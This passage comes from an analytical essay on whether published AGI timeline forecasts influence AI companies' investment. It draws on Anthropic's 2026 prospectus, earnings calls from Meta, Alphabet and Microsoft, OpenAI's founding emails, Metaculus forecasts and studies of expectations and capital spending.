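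Events before the IPO suggest that investors paid close attention to Anthropic's accounts. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors lowered their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event. This is weak evidence, because share prices were falling around the world at the time and investors were already worried about the cost of the AI boom.

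The IPO also probably did not determine how much Anthropic would spend in the following year. The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But it already held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay the $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months without the IPO proceeds.

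Most of that cash came from private investors. In February 2026 they valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and in May at $965 billion. If AGI forecasts helped Anthropic raise money, they probably did so mainly in these earlier rounds, for which few documents are public. Its revenue was also growing very quickly in those months, so investors had an obvious reason to pay more that didn't depend on forecasts.

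### SpaceX and CoreWeave

Companies have gradually widened what they count as their potential market. Snowflake, which sells data storage, multiplied the number of possible customers by what each might spend. In 2020, Airbnb estimated its market at $3.4 trillion by counting all spending on the kinds of travel and accommodation it serves. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX estimated its market at $28.5 trillion, most of it from AI, and called this the largest market of its kind in human history. It then sold shares at $135, and they began trading at $150.

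Market forecasts from different companies are also not independent of one another. Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power, so an analyst who treats SpaceX's AI sales as confirmation of Anthropic's optimism is partly counting that optimism twice.

CoreWeave, which builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, went public in March 2025. Its prospectus cited a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the market for AI computing would grow from $79 billion in 2023 to $399 billion in 2028. Investors still paid $40 a share, less than the $47 to $55 the company had hoped for.

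According to the prospectus, CoreWeave was also building so much because customers had signed long contracts. Microsoft alone accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A forecast could have influenced CoreWeave's construction indirectly, by leading Microsoft to order more capacity.

### How securities law shapes the text

A prospectus is a poor record of what executives believe. Since 1995 a federal statute has protected listed American companies from many lawsuits over mistaken forecasts, as long as they label them as forecasts and warn readers what could go wrong. But Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from this protection. People who buy shares in an IPO can also sue over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

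Courts still tend to excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings, and they treat sincere opinions more leniently than claims of fact. This may be one reason Anthropic introduced its largest claims with "We believe". But the safest course is to leave a risky forecast out, so an executive who expects AGI in 2029 and has built the budget around it has little to gain from publishing the date.

The absence of an AGI timeline from a prospectus is therefore very weak evidence that timelines had no influence on the company. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that an AGI forecast influenced a company's plans. If 5% of influenced companies and 1% of the others would print an AGI date in a prospectus, finding no date lowers the probability of influence only from 30% to 29%.

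Companies have the opposite incentive with warnings, because a company that warns of a danger is harder to sue if the danger materialises. Its lawyers may therefore want the warning whether or not its executives are worried about it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Mowshowitz, however, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

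The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy. SEC staff do comment on drafts, however, and may ask companies to justify their claims. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before filing publicly. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive versions of the filing to find changes that SEC comments may have prompted.

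A researcher could also use the same drafts for process tracing, by checking when a forecast entered the text and whether the spending plans changed at the same time. The warning about accelerating research would be a good place to start. But companies also revise their filings because their business has changed, so a new sentence may not be a response to a question from the SEC.

Executives can also be guarded outside the prospectus during an offering. Anthropic declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the rules on what companies may say at that time. After the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe. Mowshowitz had understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.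 The promise may be compatible with that reading, but an investor who had read only the prospectus would probably have expected Anthropic to be less willing to slow down.

### Talking about AI and investing in it

Studies of ordinary companies give another reason not to infer spending from text. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measured how often firms used AI terms when describing their past investments in annual reports and earnings calls. As a measure of actual investment, she used the share of their employees with AI skills, taken from LinkedIn data. For each year she ranked every firm against its peers on both measures and subtracted one rank from the other. A firm that ranks higher on AI terms than on AI skills is "AI washing", and one that ranks lower is "AI hushing".

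How much firms talked about AI was not significantly related to how much they invested in it. When rivals had spent more on research relative to a firm, the firm increased both its AI investment and its talk about AI, but the talk increased more. A one-standard-deviation rise in this competitive pressure was associated with a 0.15-standard-deviation rise in overstatement. Ju found an effect in the same direction when she used only the variation in rivals' research that came from state tax credits, which makes it less likely that a common cause explains the result.

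Investors also seem to have initially overvalued firms that overstated their AI investment, then corrected the mistake. Buying shares in firms that understated their AI investment and betting against those that overstated it would have earned abnormal returns over the next one to two years.

Ju suggests that some managers justify the exaggeration to themselves by reasoning that it will attract the capital they need to make their claims true. That would resemble a self-fulfilling forecast, but she does not test whether it works. Her measure excludes plans and general remarks about the future of AI, so it doesn't capture forecasts, and it counts staff rather than chips or buildings. Still, if firms' descriptions of what they have already done are this unreliable, a researcher will learn very little about who acted on an AGI forecast by counting mentions of AGI in annual reports.

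### Private pitches and a fund built on a forecast

Companies can be more open when they pitch to private investors, although fraud law still applies. In a pitch that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic said it wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost about $1 billion over eighteen months. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

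The prediction that it would be too late by 2027 gave investors a reason to invest immediately. It has not come true so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic itself struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. He reads the prospectus as repeating the argument, with recursive self-improvement as the new point of no return. Anthropic did raise the money, but its investors could also try its models and talk to its researchers. Without the investors' internal memos, we can't tell how much the prediction influenced them.

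Some investment firms use trend data in their published essays. In *2026: This is AGI*, two partners at the venture-capital firm Sequoia extended the trend in METR's time horizon and concluded that by 2034 AI agents would do work that takes a human expert a full year. They gave this as a reason for founders to build companies around such agents. Venture capitalists benefit when founders believe this, and the essay doesn't show whether the firm approved or rejected any investment because of METR's data. Other analysts start from a company's accounts. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) asked what Anthropic's prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

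Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the clearest case of a forecast directing investment. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a fund of the same name to invest in companies that would profit if he was right. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Investors are unlikely to have given so much money to someone in his early twenties with no record as a fund manager without the essays. They may have valued his contacts and inside knowledge as well as his predicted dates, but the forecast very probably changed some decisions, which is the fourth rung.

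The prospectuses are firm evidence only up to the second rung, because they show which forecasts companies cited but not what the companies or their investors would have done without them. The fund's success is not evidence for the fifth rung, because the fund would have made money by correctly predicting a boom even if Aschenbrenner had done nothing to cause it. Buying shares on the stock exchange also affects construction only indirectly, by making it cheaper for companies to raise money, and $1.5 billion is less than 2% of what Anthropic alone raised in its IPO.

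## The reasons companies give for building data centres

Listed companies can talk about the future more freely than a company preparing its IPO, and their executives do so on quarterly earnings calls. The largest builders of data centres have given four main reasons for raising capital spending: customers have signed orders, existing capacity is too small, rivals may get ahead, and AI may soon become much more capable. Only the last directly matches the critics' claim, and executives usually combine it with other reasons.

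### Meta and the most optimistic cases

Mark Zuckerberg has been unusually open in tying Meta's spending to predictions of superintelligence. In July 2025 he told investors that it was coming "sooner rather than later", though probably in years, not quarters, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Three months later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that some people expect superintelligence within a few years and others expect it to take five, seven or more. He wanted to build capacity early so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases".

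He also said that if the optimists were wrong, Meta could use the extra computing power profitably in its advertising and recommendation systems, and that other companies were asking almost every week to buy some. At worst, he said, Meta would accept some losses and build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had.

A standard result from inventory planning shows why these fallbacks matter. Let U be the profit a company misses on each unit of capacity it lacks, and O its loss on each unit that stands idle. The company maximises its expected profit by building enough to meet demand with probability

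U / (U + O)

With invented values of U = 4 and O = 1, the company should build enough to have an 80% chance of meeting demand. If the advertising business can use most of the spare chips, O falls to 0.25 and the probability rises to 94%. The company's spending then depends on the most optimistic outcomes it takes seriously, and hardly at all on whether a typical forecaster expects AGI in 2032 or 2040. A scenario such as *AI 2027* could therefore influence the company more than a survey of researchers could, provided its executives would otherwise have dismissed early dates.

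Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, put more weight on the shortage of capacity. In July 2025 she expected capital spending to grow by about as many dollars in 2026 as in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By October she expected "notably larger" growth, because Meta needed more computing than it had expected the previous quarter. The superintelligence laboratory's needs were growing fastest, but those of the existing business were growing too. Zuckerberg's public view of superintelligence had changed little in those three months, so it does not explain the higher forecast very well.

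Meta had not finished its 2026 budget when Zuckerberg spoke, so he wasn't simply justifying a figure it had already set. But analysts on the call were asking whether the spending would pay off, which gave him good reason to argue that building too much would cost little. To measure how much superintelligence forecasts influenced Meta's plans, we would need to know how much it would have built for advertising and recommendations alone.

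### Orders, shortages and rivals

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made a similar argument in July 2024 without giving a date for AGI. A Barclays analyst had asked whether the industry might have built too much AI capacity by the following year, and Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Sherwood News reported. In the formula above, he was claiming that U is much larger than O. He also spoke of the disadvantage of not being "in the front", according to the NZ Herald, which suggests he was thinking about rivals. Alphabet had spent $13 billion on capex that quarter, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

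Two years later, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had grown 82% in a year, and credited strong demand for AI. That growth may explain Alphabet's spending in 2026 but cannot explain its spending in 2024.

Microsoft and Amazon have mostly cited demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of capacity for many quarters and had not caught up as she had expected. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in February 2025 that his company doesn't buy data-centre equipment without significant signs of demand.

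As with CoreWeave, a signed order may depend on the customer's forecast. GeekWire reports that OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft has a contract, but OpenAI can only pay if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it.

| Reason | Example | How a forecast could still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Microsoft's contract with OpenAI | The customer may have ordered because of one |
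| Shortage of capacity | Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | Hardly at all for today's shortage, more for capacity that opens in 2028 |
| Fear of rivals | Alphabet, 2024 | A rival's lead is more alarming if AI is about to improve a lot |
| Expected AI capability | Meta, 2025 | Directly, though other uses for the chips make the date less important |

### How an error of one year could ruin a company

Anthropic has no advertising business that could use spare chips, so buying too many is much more dangerous for it than for Meta. Dario Amodei explained this risk on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, repeatedly asked him why he was buying far less computing power than that forecast seemed to justify.

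He answered that revenue arrives later than capability. Even if AI discovered a cure for every disease, companies would still have to run clinical trials, manufacture the drugs and get them to patients. But an AI company must reserve data centres a year or two before it needs them, so it has to guess its future revenue.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025, according to figures The Decoder took from Amodei. At that pace, it would reach an annual rate of $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. He said fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold would also ruin it.

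A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a company has revenue of $10 billion a year and must order the computing power it will use at the end of 2027. Half of that power will go to research and half to serving customers, and computing is the company's only cost. Each dollar spent on serving customers supports up to $3 of revenue, a ratio Amodei used in his own toy model. The company can order either $600 billion or $200 billion of computing a year. The growth rates and orders are illustrative, and all figures are yearly rates in billions of dollars.

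| Growth in demand | Demand at the end of 2027 | Profit if it ordered 600 | Profit if it ordered 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | 1,000 | +300 | +100 |
| Fivefold in both years | 250 | −350 | +50 |
| Tenfold, but a year late | 100 | −500 | −100 |

If growth continues, the larger order earns three times as much as the smaller one, which would leave the company unable to serve most of its customers. But if growth comes a year late, the larger order loses $500 billion a year. Even Anthropic's record IPO raised only $81.3 billion, so investors could hardly cover that loss. They might cover some of the $100 billion lost on the smaller order.

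Amodei believes AGI is imminent but still plans his purchases around revenue, so he is a strong counterexample to the idea that people with this belief will spend accordingly. He suspected that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded exciting. If he is right, talk of AGI may influence them more than it influences him, but he has an obvious interest in making his rivals look reckless.

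An over-optimistic forecast of demand could also speed up AI research and bring better models sooner. In Amodei's toy model, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion worth, serving them takes $30 billion of computing, so the company loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of computing for research instead of $50 billion. Amodei expects only a small gain from the extra computing, because returns to research computing diminish quickly.

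In 2026, by contrast, a forecast of tenfold yearly growth would have been too low. That growth would have raised Anthropic's annualised revenue from $10 billion in January to about $42 billion by mid-August, but its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic signed its large agreements with Amazon and SpaceXAI between April and October, while revenue was above the trend. This timing fits Amodei's account of buying in step with revenue, although Anthropic's models were also improving in those months.

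### Warnings and the first AGI laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

DeepMind's early funding partly supports the claim. Its founders met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's venture fund became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to share Yudkowsky's concerns, also invested. Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had put money into DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a profit.

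Capability news is an unlikely common cause here, because there was so little of it in 2010, two years before neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition. DeepMind had no product, so investors had little reason to back it unless they thought AGI was possible. But its founders also believed AGI was possible and could have told investors so without Yudkowsky. His writing and his institute's conference probably helped them find people who would listen.

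The early investments were also small. The large sum came in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. The month before, DeepMind had published a program that learned to play Atari games, so this result may well have mattered more to Google than any forecast.

The influence of warnings is harder to separate from that of capability news in OpenAI's case, because DeepMind and others had made visible progress by the time it started in December 2015. Altman combined a forecast with fear of a rival in a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became public through litigation. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

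The emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, also combine forecasts about AGI with fear of a competitor. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". A competitor's lead would have frightened them much less if they hadn't expected AGI to be powerful and dangerous.

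Warnings therefore probably influenced the founding of OpenAI. Altman is a good witness to that decision because he took part in it, but he made his remark about Yudkowsky more than seven years later, and he may have enjoyed crediting a prominent critic with helping the industry. It is far less clear how much the warnings brought AGI closer, since Google was building AI anyway.

### OpenAI's estimate of what AGI would cost

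OpenAI began as a non-profit. It says that in early 2017 its leaders began calculating how much computing power AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Donations fell far short of that. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk gave less than $45 million and all other donors together gave a little over twice as much.

In a July 2017 email, Sutskever argued that breakthroughs usually come from models that take seven to ten days to train, so faster hardware makes larger breakthroughs possible. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. After about four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power for AGI, but researchers would need another two to four years to find the right algorithm. OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially, but he thought AGI would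 ultimately need "less than $10B in hardware".

Sutskever's immediate request was to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million, plus $5 to $6 million to run them for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000.

The estimate was based on experience as well as speculation. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and had found that this took far more computing power than expected. When the program beat the world's best players in one-on-one games on 11 August 2017, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". In January 2018 he gave Google's lead as another reason, warning that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

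The estimate of computing needs, however, best explains why OpenAI wanted a for-profit company. If its leaders had thought $100 million would be enough, donations could have covered it. The forecast very probably changed their decision, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence. The Dota victory seems to have affected the timing, and Google's lead made the decision more urgent.

The forecast was not very accurate. Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI's contract with Azure is now worth 25 times the $10 billion he estimated. Underestimating the cost may have helped, because a project that needs $10 billion looks more feasible than one that needs hundreds of billions.

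Both sides in the lawsuit selected documents that supported them. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and in another post it accuses Musk of picking misleading extracts from Brockman's private journal. The 2017 emails are still better evidence than an earnings call, because the people writing them were trying to persuade one another rather than the public.

### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

Microsoft heard ambitious predictions about AI well before it invested in OpenAI. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers for the Dota project. Altman followed up in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The discounts he wanted were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sherwood News. GeekWire reports that Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, said the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Microsoft declined,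 and OpenAI took the project to Google.

Microsoft's executives were still unimpressed by AGI in January 2018. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and wasn't sure that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price.

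By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind and was "very, very worried", as he told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been highly dismissive of AI laboratories while they competed to build game-playing programs, but took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure for language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model, even though Google had published the design. Meanwhile, Google had put such models into its products, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had risen by 10 percentage points.

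Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, writing that it explained why he wanted to invest. Scott and Hood then asked the board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, which GeekWire describes in its report on Scott's testimony, they argued that Google was ahead because of its infrastructure and that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. Microsoft also wanted a customer demanding enough to show what Azure still lacked.

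A rival's lead, visible in working products, therefore seems to have influenced this decision much more than a prediction of AGI did. The emails come close to proving this, but most of Scott's message is redacted, so he may have discussed AGI in the hidden parts. Microsoft also had more to gain than in 2017, when OpenAI had mainly asked for cheap computing. OpenAI had since created a company in which Microsoft could invest, and Microsoft would get exclusive cloud rights and a licence to the technology.

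Microsoft relied on a technical forecast when it chose OpenAI as its partner. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself, but Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they considered its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. They were judging which method would improve, and they didn't need to predict when AGI would arrive to do that.

In his email, Scott gave practical reasons for the investment, such as the six months Microsoft had spent copying BERT. When the companies announced the deal in July 2019, Altman said that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", and Nadella expressed a similar view. Read alone, the announcement could easily suggest that belief in AGI had attracted the money.

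### Private forecasts and published ones

Every large investment depends on some private forecast, because the company must expect the money to come back. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that, according to planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion on its early investments in OpenAI, roughly seven times the about $13 billion it had invested. That target may well have affected what Microsoft did, but nobody outside the companies involved could have acted on it before a court disclosed it in May 2026.

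The critics are mainly concerned with predictions that persuade other people. The AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), for example, describes talk of AGI as "a driver of continued investment" as well as a tool for marketing and recruitment. If private business plans counted as support for the critics' claim, it would be true of every industry, not just AI.

Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk supports the critics better than anything else in these records. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that there was a "very large appetite for investments" among them. A prediction was part of OpenAI's pitch, and its founders thought it worked. But they made the prediction in person, where they could show the Dota result and potential investors could ask questions. A published date from an unknown forecaster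 would probably have been much less persuasive.

Microsoft also wanted to see revenue before it invested more. In 2022 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI. The investment could be as large as $10 billion, 100 times the revenue target. Microsoft must therefore have expected far more growth, but OpenAI's predictions alone were evidently not enough to persuade it to invest.

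Published forecasts could still have shaped the private ones. Sutskever, Scott and Amodei had all read other people's predictions, and executives rarely record where an expectation came from. But none of the emails discussed here cites a published AGI timeline as a reason to spend. The senders mostly argue from their own experiments, what Google had already built, and how much money they thought they could raise.

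## Whether spending follows changes in forecasts

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed several times since early 2025, and the largest builders of data centres update their spending plans every quarter. If spending follows these forecasts, companies should plan to spend more when the forecast dates move closer and less when they move further away.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets an easier standard than *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Andrews and Farboodi used to label model releases. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, also revises its forecasts regularly, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet,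 Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders. The figures for 2025 and spring 2026 come from a count by the *Financial Times*.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | AI Futures Project | Capex of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | | |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | | |
| Late 2025 | October 2027 | | AGI around 2030 (Kokotajlo) | About $410 billion spent in 2025 |
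| January 2026 | | | | Over $640 billion planned for 2026 |
| February to March 2026 | | April 2033, then September 2032 | | |
| Spring 2026 | | | METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months | About $725 billion |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | | $720–745 billion |
| August 2026 | | | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | |
| October 2026 | | | | $720–740 billion |
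| November 2026 | | | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Meanwhile, the four companies went from spending about $410 billion a year to planning about $725 billion, 77% more. This is evidence against a simple link in which companies adjust their budgets to match the published date.

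### How far the dates really moved

Most of the 16-month shift in the median forecast date is time that passed between the two forecasts. In August 2025 the median forecaster expected weakly general AI in about 20 months, and in July 2026 in about 25 months, so the expected wait grew by only about five months. That is small compared with the disagreement among forecasts. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from January 2026 to June 2030.

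The starting point also matters. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2027, about 32 months away, and the expected wait has shortened since then. The date for the first general AI system moved only about three months later between February 2025 and July 2026, so the wait fell from about seven and a half years to a little over six.

The Metaculus dates changed little while spending rose by three quarters. The change in dates was too small to suggest that forecasters had lost faith in AI, and it could explain such a rise in spending only if companies were extremely sensitive to forecasts.

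Spending may also influence the forecasts. By October 2025, the Metaculus page for weakly general AI listed multi-year computing contracts and delays in connecting data centres to the grid among the factors, although nobody had voted for either. If forecasters had come to expect AI sooner because of bigger budgets, their predicted date should have moved closer in 2026.

The AI Futures forecasts fit the spending better, because their predicted dates moved closer during 2026. But their entries in the table describe different milestones. The superhuman AI researcher milestone, for example, is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The November revision was also largely a response to news about AI capabilities. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single reason was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up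 research at Anthropic. They estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given progress that fast less than a 4% chance by November.

They then made new forecasts with several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the forecasters urge companies to do so. If companies raise their budgets in early 2027, they could be responding to these forecasts, to METR's findings or to Anthropic's own results.

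### What could hide a link

Companies plan data centres long before they pay for them, so a forecast might affect spending a year or more later. A one-year delay fits the 2026 budgets reasonably well. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved six months closer between February and August 2025, and spending plans jumped in January 2026.

The idea that spending follows forecasts fits the plans for 2027 less well, because they follow a year in which the forecast date moved later. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet as expecting a significant increase. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. None of the three has given a total for 2027. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Alphabet will spend more than $300 billion, but in the passage it quotes, Alphabet's finance chief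 gives no figure and only promises details with the fourth-quarter results.

Outside estimates of 2027 spending are around $1 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend that much unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX is unusual in having its own figure. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, as Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports from the *Financial Times*.

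The delay could also be longer than a year. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years. Even if its executives became much more sceptical about AGI, the company's spending would take a long time to fall.

Executives may also follow forecasts other than the Metaculus median. Dario Amodei has his own forecast date, and Mark Zuckerberg has said he builds for the most optimistic cases, so a change in the median might not matter to either of them. Others seem to think mainly about sales. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's and Alphabet's October 2026 earnings calls. Andy Jassy predicted that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

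Revenue growth is probably the best explanation for why budgets have not followed forecast dates, because revenue grew much faster than even optimists expected. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Tripling was at the high end of what respondents expected, though, and tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

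The same forecasters predicted the results of several AI capability tests well. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. So people can be roughly right about AI capabilities and still be surprised by revenue. A company that based its budget on sales would have raised it a lot in 2026 without changing its forecast of when AGI would arrive.

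### The market fall of October 2026

In October 2026 investors became much less willing to pay for data centres. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October and had fallen 7.8% by the end of the month, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. An index of chipmakers fell more than 15% that month.

The press mostly gave financial explanations. CNA's *AI infrastructure firms slump as US rate hike bets rise* links the falls of 14 October to higher interest rates, which make it more expensive to borrow for chips and buildings. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) attributes the fall in tech stocks to the debt companies had taken on. At the end of the month, the four largest spenders lost about $900 billion of market value after their results. Alphabet alone lost $500 billion, though investors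 were also worried about its search advertising, as Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) explains.

The fall hit companies that depend on borrowed money hardest. Shares in "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips, fell well over 30% in October. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%, a sign that investors feared it might not repay them. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix cancelled a share offering for its data-storage business Solidigm. These details come from Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*, a repost of a CNBC report. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes Musk as saying that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend solely on AI data centres. Musk competes with some of those companies, but CoreWeave's bond yields support his claim.

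The four large companies hardly changed their plans. Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Microsoft's figure covers the financial year to June 2027, so the totals in the table mix slightly different periods. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, or $210 billion including Amazon's finance leases, compared with $113 billion a year earlier.

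The October fall shows that funding can become scarce without any clear change in AGI forecasts. It may also make forecasts more important in future. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta about $95 billion. When these companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, outsiders' belief in AGI mattered little, but now they have to persuade investors.

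### What finance chiefs expect and what they spend

There is good evidence that companies invest more when they expect higher profits. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used 56 quarters of data from a Duke University survey that asks chief financial officers how much they expect their company's earnings and capital spending to grow over the next year. When expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.6 points higher, and so was actual investment growth over the following year. The relationship held when they controlled for share prices, credit conditions, past profits and economic uncertainty.

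Planned investment could explain expected earnings, since a company that builds a factory hopes to sell more. Gennaioli and colleagues think this is unlikely, because new equipment seldom pays off within a year and is a small addition to what a company already owns. But they did not try to separate expectations from the information behind them, so strong sales could be raising both expected earnings and planned investment.

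They also studied forecasts by stock analysts, which are closer to the published AI forecasts that critics worry about. The analysts' forecasts were about half as strongly related to investment plans as the finance chiefs' own expectations were. Analysts and finance chiefs often agreed, so this relationship does not show that companies followed the analysts. Both groups were also predicting earnings over the next twelve months, which affect a budget much more directly than a date for AGI does.

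The finance chiefs made predictable mistakes, apparently because they extrapolated too much from recent results. An AI company could therefore build too many data centres after a year of rapid growth, even if nobody there had read a forecast of AI progress.

### Working backwards from spending to beliefs

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from companies' spending what they must believe to justify it. Their data cover the same four companies and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and that spending only replaced what wore out, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.

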